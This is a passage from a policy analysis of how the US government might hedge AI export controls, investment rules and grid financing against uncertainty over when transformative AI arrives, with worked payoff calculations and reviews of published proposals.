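Equipment controls are well suited to an expiry date, or sunset clause. If Congress passed countrywide controls like those in the MATCH Act, it could set the servicing ban to expire in 2032 unless renewed, or sooner if Chinese companies began selling advanced DUV machines in volume. Without an expiry date, ending the ban would take a new law, and Winter and Bullock count only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

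Policies sometimes continue past their expiry dates. The main US export control law lapsed in 1994, and for most of the next 24 years presidents kept the controls going under emergency powers. Expiry dates are also risky if AI comes early, because Congress could miss the renewal vote and let the ban lapse in the decisive year. Putting the renewal in the annual defence bill, which almost always passes, would make that less likely.

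On investment, the Treasury could keep the existing ban and notification requirements, and broaden them only after Europe, Japan and the Gulf states adopt similar rules. A broad ban would fail mainly because other countries' investors would replace the American money, so the trigger depends on allies rather than AI progress. The Treasury could also keep its compute thresholds but reset them each year, for instance to a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, which would keep leading Chinese developers under the ban and spare small ones.

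On the grid, Fist and colleagues propose a Grid Infrastructure Fund. Developers would pay the cost of supplying their campuses and contribute to an insurance pool, which would protect other customers if a developer never built a campus after the utility had built the connection. Consider the 1 GW campus whose developer goes bankrupt after two years and leaves other customers with $1,245 million in charges. If one campus in ten fails this way:

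fair premium = 0.1 × $1,245 million ≈ $125 million per campus

Each campus would contribute $125 million, about 0.3% of its construction cost. If 100 campuses join, the pool holds $12.5 billion, enough to cover ten failures. But insurance works best when failures are independent, and many campuses could fail together if transformative AI arrives late. Thirty failures would cause about $37 billion in losses, $25 billion more than the pool holds. Developers should still post deposits or guarantees from their parent companies. The pool should also cover campuses that open and then close early, which the proposal doesn't mention.

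### What an imperfect signal is worth

A government that hedges can wait for better information before it commits itself. In the three-option example with even odds of early and late arrival, selling older chips has the highest expected payoff, 2.5. Now suppose the government gets a signal that points to early or late arrival and is right 80% of the time in either case. If it points to early arrival, the chance of early arrival rises to 80%:

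- ban: 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 4 = 5.6
- older chips only: 0.8 × 5 = 4.0
- free sale: 0.2 × 2 = 0.4

If it points to late arrival, the chance of early arrival falls to 20%:

- ban: 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.6
- older chips only: 0.2 × 5 = 1.0
- free sale: 0.8 × 2 = 1.6

The government would ban sales after the first signal and allow them freely after the second. Each signal is equally likely, so the expected payoff is 0.5 × 5.6 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 3.6. The signal is worth 3.6 − 2.5 = 1.1, compared with 2.5 for a perfect signal.

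Changing policy is also disruptive, since officials must write new rules, companies must rearrange their sales and allies must adjust. The payoffs in the next table include a deduction for this disruption whenever the government leaves the older-chips policy.

| How often the signal is right | Value if switching is free | Value if a switch costs 0.5 | Value if a switch costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
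| 60% | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

When switching policies costs 1, the government should ignore an 80% signal of late arrival, because switching to free sale would bring 1.6 − 1 = 0.6, while continuing to sell older chips would bring 1.0. It should still act on a signal of early arrival. Once the switching cost reaches 1.6, the 80% signal has no value, because the government would keep selling older chips whichever signal it received.

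A signal is also worth less if it arrives later. If a share *w* of the final payoff depends on what the government does before the signal arrives, the signal can improve only the rest, so it is worth 1.1 × (1 − *w*), or 0.55 when *w* is one half. A second signal adds less than the first. Two independent signals that are each right 80% of the time are worth about 1.4 together. If both rely on the same company's data, the second may add almost nothing.

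The same reasoning gives triggers for the packages. Let *L* be the chance of late arrival. The hedged package has an expected regret of 2.5 − 1.5*L*, and the package that denies chips but keeps everything else moderate has 1 + 3*L*. The gain from moving to denial is the difference:

gain = (2.5 − 1.5*L*) − (1 + 3*L*) = 1.5 − 4.5*L*

If switching carried no penalty, the government should change policy whenever *L* crossed 33%. If each switch carries a half-point penalty, it should adopt denial only when *L* falls below 22% and go back only when *L* rises above 44%. Between those figures, it should keep its current policy. This gap stops the government from changing its chip rules each time forecasters revise their dates by a few months.

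### Signs that would move the odds

| Sign | Where a government could look | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more of the research at AI companies, and people check less of it | Evaluators inside the companies, such as METR; company figures on staff and compute | Earlier arrival |
| Test scores rise faster than their past trend | Epoch AI; METR; the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Earlier capable AI, and perhaps earlier arrival |
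| Companies move from trying AI to reorganising around it | Census Bureau business surveys; Federal Reserve studies | Earlier arrival |
| Annual growth in output per person rises by two percentage points | National statistical offices | Arrival under way |
| Data centre spending falls for several quarters | Company accounts; bond prices | Later arrival |
| Chinese models match American ones in fewer months | CAISI; Epoch AI | Easier copying |
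| Chinese companies sell their own advanced lithography machines | Customs records; laboratories that take chips apart | Weaker equipment controls |

The sources sometimes disagree about the pace of AI progress. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that Anthropic's own tests show its Mythos models starting a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August. A simple METR model projects that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, but IFP notes that full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI is now an integral part of research at leading companies, but that only some observers conclude that full automation is on the way.

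Fist and colleagues suggest more specific measures. Companies could report how much compute they spend on experiments that AI designed, how often people review AI's work, and how far their internal models are ahead of the ones they sell. Most of this information is now private. Companies have reasons to overstate their progress when selling AI and to understate it when they fear regulation, so evaluators with inside access are a better source than press releases.

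A government can also ask forecasters in advance how much a sign should change its expectations. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey, asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become more than three times faster if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. The sample was small, but an agency could repeat the survey every year with more respondents and base its triggers on the answers.

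Suppose an official puts the chance of late arrival at 40%. A sign of early arrival that is right 80% of the time cuts this to 14%, because (0.4 × 0.2) ÷ (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.14. That is below 22%, so it justifies chip denial. A sign that is right only 60% of the time cuts it only to 31%, so the official should keep the hedged package. Capability tests may be closer to 60% reliable as signs of transformation, since AI has recently done much better on tests than forecasters expected without yet changing the economy much.

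Growth statistics are more reliable but slow. The test for arrival needs three years of fast growth, so it is too slow to trigger tightening and works better as a reason to loosen. If output per person is still growing at its usual rate in 2032, the government has good evidence that the early scenario didn't happen.

### Do the low-regret lists cost little if AI is late?

Several authors have proposed measures for governments that are unsure when transformative AI will arrive. IFP's August report came after more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. IFP's five criteria for such measures include low cost, or clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely. The criteria also rule out measures that put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or that create a regulator whose powers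 someone is likely to misuse. Under IFP's proposal, the government would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research and encourage any company that crossed one to move staff and compute to safety work or to spreading existing AI.

Most of IFP's 23 recommendations would cause little regret if transformative AI arrived late. The largest recurring expense for AI oversight is a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI. That would total about $1.3 billion over 15 years, or 3% of the price of one 1 GW campus. A prototype data centre secure enough to protect models from foreign spies would cost $37–50 million. Barely 50 people now work on methods for checking how a rival uses its AI chips, and their work would still be useful in 2037 if the United States and China wanted an agreement then. The grid recommendations would also cause little regret if developers paid for what they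 requested.

Two recommendations do not pass. One would extend controls on immersion lithography machines, the most advanced DUV type, to all of China, and the other would close gaps in chip controls, including H200 sales. These resemble countrywide equipment controls and chip denial, which both score −4 if AI is late and easy to copy. The authors would reply that a longer lead gives time and bargaining power, and that it could exceed two years with better security and limits on distillation. But their criterion is whether a measure is worthwhile if automated research turns out to be unlikely. A control can meet that criterion over a few years of ordinary competition and still do badly if the contest lasts until 2040.

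In his newsletter *Import AI 405*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) gives a shorter list of four kinds of "no regret" action: building up independent testing of AI, monitoring AI's effects on the economy, investing in chip factories and electricity, and making AI developers more secure. The first two cost little in any scenario. Investment in chip factories and electricity could cost a great deal if demand came ten years late, unless private companies carried the risk. Clark also names actions that a government would regret if AI came late, such as imposing extreme security on AI companies or requiring tests before release. Extreme security would slow research for years. Required tests may belong on the "no regret" list, because a quick test for a few dangerous abilities would delay each model only slightly, and the government could drop the requirement later.

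Clark admitted that the four actions would almost certainly not be enough if powerful AI arrived in 2026 or 2027. Dario Amodei has since made the same point about the policies of his own company, Anthropic. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that Anthropic and others had focused on measures that preserve options, including transparency laws and chip controls, and that the government now needs binding tests for the most powerful models.

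Whether chip controls preserve options depends on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives early, denying sales keeps more options open, because a government can't recall chips after they are sold. If it arrives late, selling is easier to undo. Chips sold in 2027 will be a tiny part of China's compute in 2037, but customers who switched to Huawei because of the controls may never come back.

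Winter and Bullock propose a strategy they call "radical optionality", in which governments would avoid heavy regulation for now and build the ability to regulate well later. Governments would require companies to report on their models, protect whistleblowers, hire experts and write rules that take effect only under stated conditions. Winter and Bullock argue that the stakes justify spending an "almost unlimited amount of money", even if any one measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing. They concede that their policies would be mostly redundant if AI progress levels off and transformative systems are not coming.

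The individual measures are cheap, but following that spending rule at $10 billion a year would cost $150 billion over fifteen years of preparation. Skills also go out of date, so an agency that hires experts in 2027 has to keep replacing them until transformative AI arrives. The strategy assumes a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years. In a shorter version, Bullock (2026) extends this to about fifteen years, which better fits the late scenarios. A steady budget of a few hundred million dollars a year, with room to grow if a trigger is met, would keep most of the benefit.

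Critics also fear that a government with new powers will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock concede that this could happen and rely on oversight by elected officials. The risk grows with time, since if Congress created a power in 2027, two presidential elections would follow before 2036. Winter and Bullock make a stronger case against blocking state AI laws before Congress decides what should replace them, because a block would be hard to reverse.

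Dean Ball, the lead writer of the 2025 AI Action Plan, is more cautious about regulation. In Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*, he says he needs much more confidence in a prediction to recommend a costly policy than to make a personal decision, because rules lock in the assumptions of the people who wrote them. He opposed SB 1047 but publicly named a trigger for changing his position, which was AI models learning to reflect and correct their own mistakes. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, convinced him that they had, and he later supported a milder successor, SB 53.

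Ball told Wiblin in a podcast interview that he prefers "robust" steps that people are unlikely to regret. His approach does little harm if AI comes late, but it treats waiting as safe, which is wrong for some policies. A government that waited for strong evidence before limiting lithography sales would have lost several years of the limits' effect. Ball also defends the Action Plan as a "no regrets" document. Its faster permits fit that description better than its call for stronger enforcement of compute controls, whose value depends partly on when transformative AI arrives.

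*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) supports adjustable rules with an economic model. In the model, a regulator doesn't know whether a technology is beneficial or harmful, and a company knows more but worries less about harm. The best rule lets the company develop the technology freely up to a hard limit, which the regulator raises as it grows more confident that the technology is beneficial and lowers as it grows less so. The hard limit prevents a serious failure that can occur under taxes and looser rules, when a company sees no disaster and becomes slightly more optimistic each month. The company then has just enough reason to continue, though the regulator would stop if it had the same information.

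If the technology proves harmless, the regulator keeps raising the limit, and society's only loss is that some benefits arrive later. The result holds whatever the company learns, and the regulator never has a reason to break its own rule. But the model has one regulator and one company, with no rival country. A limit on American developers doesn't bind Chinese ones, and a limit on chip sales to China pushes China to make its own chips. The model therefore supports adjustable safety rules more strongly than adjustable export controls.

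### Lifting controls and keeping promises

Governments often add controls more easily than they lift them. The Commerce Department filed its remote access rule for public inspection on November 16, and according to Morrison Foerster, it took effect on November 19. By contrast, most of the Biden administration's diffusion framework stayed on the books for 18 months after the Trump administration stopped enforcing it. Officials can expect more blame for lifting a control just before a crisis than for keeping a useless one. If transformative AI arrives late, the United States will therefore probably have more controls than it needs, unless expiry dates make repeal the default.

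Triggers also affect the rival's behaviour before they fire. If Washington announced that it would cut off chips once AI passed some test, Chinese companies would stock up first, as they did with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Beijing would also doubt any promise that Washington would loosen controls if AI arrived late. The rules on Nvidia's H20 chip changed twice within a few months in 2025, and Beijing has reason to keep building its own chip industry whatever Washington promises. If it does, a trigger for loosening would recover fewer of the lost customers than the late-arrival scores for conditional sales imply. Supply contracts with penalties for the American seller might make a promise more credible, but Washington could override them by invoking national security.

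Frequent policy changes do harm even when each one is sensible. Nvidia took its $4.5 billion charge on the H20 because Washington reversed its position on a chip the company had designed to comply with the rules. Chatham House describes the White House loosening controls while Congress tries to tighten them, and warns that American unpredictability gives allies a reason to build AI systems that don't depend on the United States. Some of those systems will remain after the policy settles, so the harm could last into scenarios where transformative AI arrives late.

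Chatham House proposes separate sets of controls on the compute needed to train powerful models, the use of those models, and cloud access to them. Washington could then adjust one set without revisiting the others, although controls that only one country enforces leave gaps.

Advance notice would also help allies plan, but it works better for loosening chip controls than for tightening them. A year's notice before tighter controls would give Chinese companies a year to stockpile, and would extend the time before the controls affect AI from two years to three. A year's notice before looser controls has neither drawback, and it would give Nvidia time to win back customers before Huawei signed them to longer contracts.
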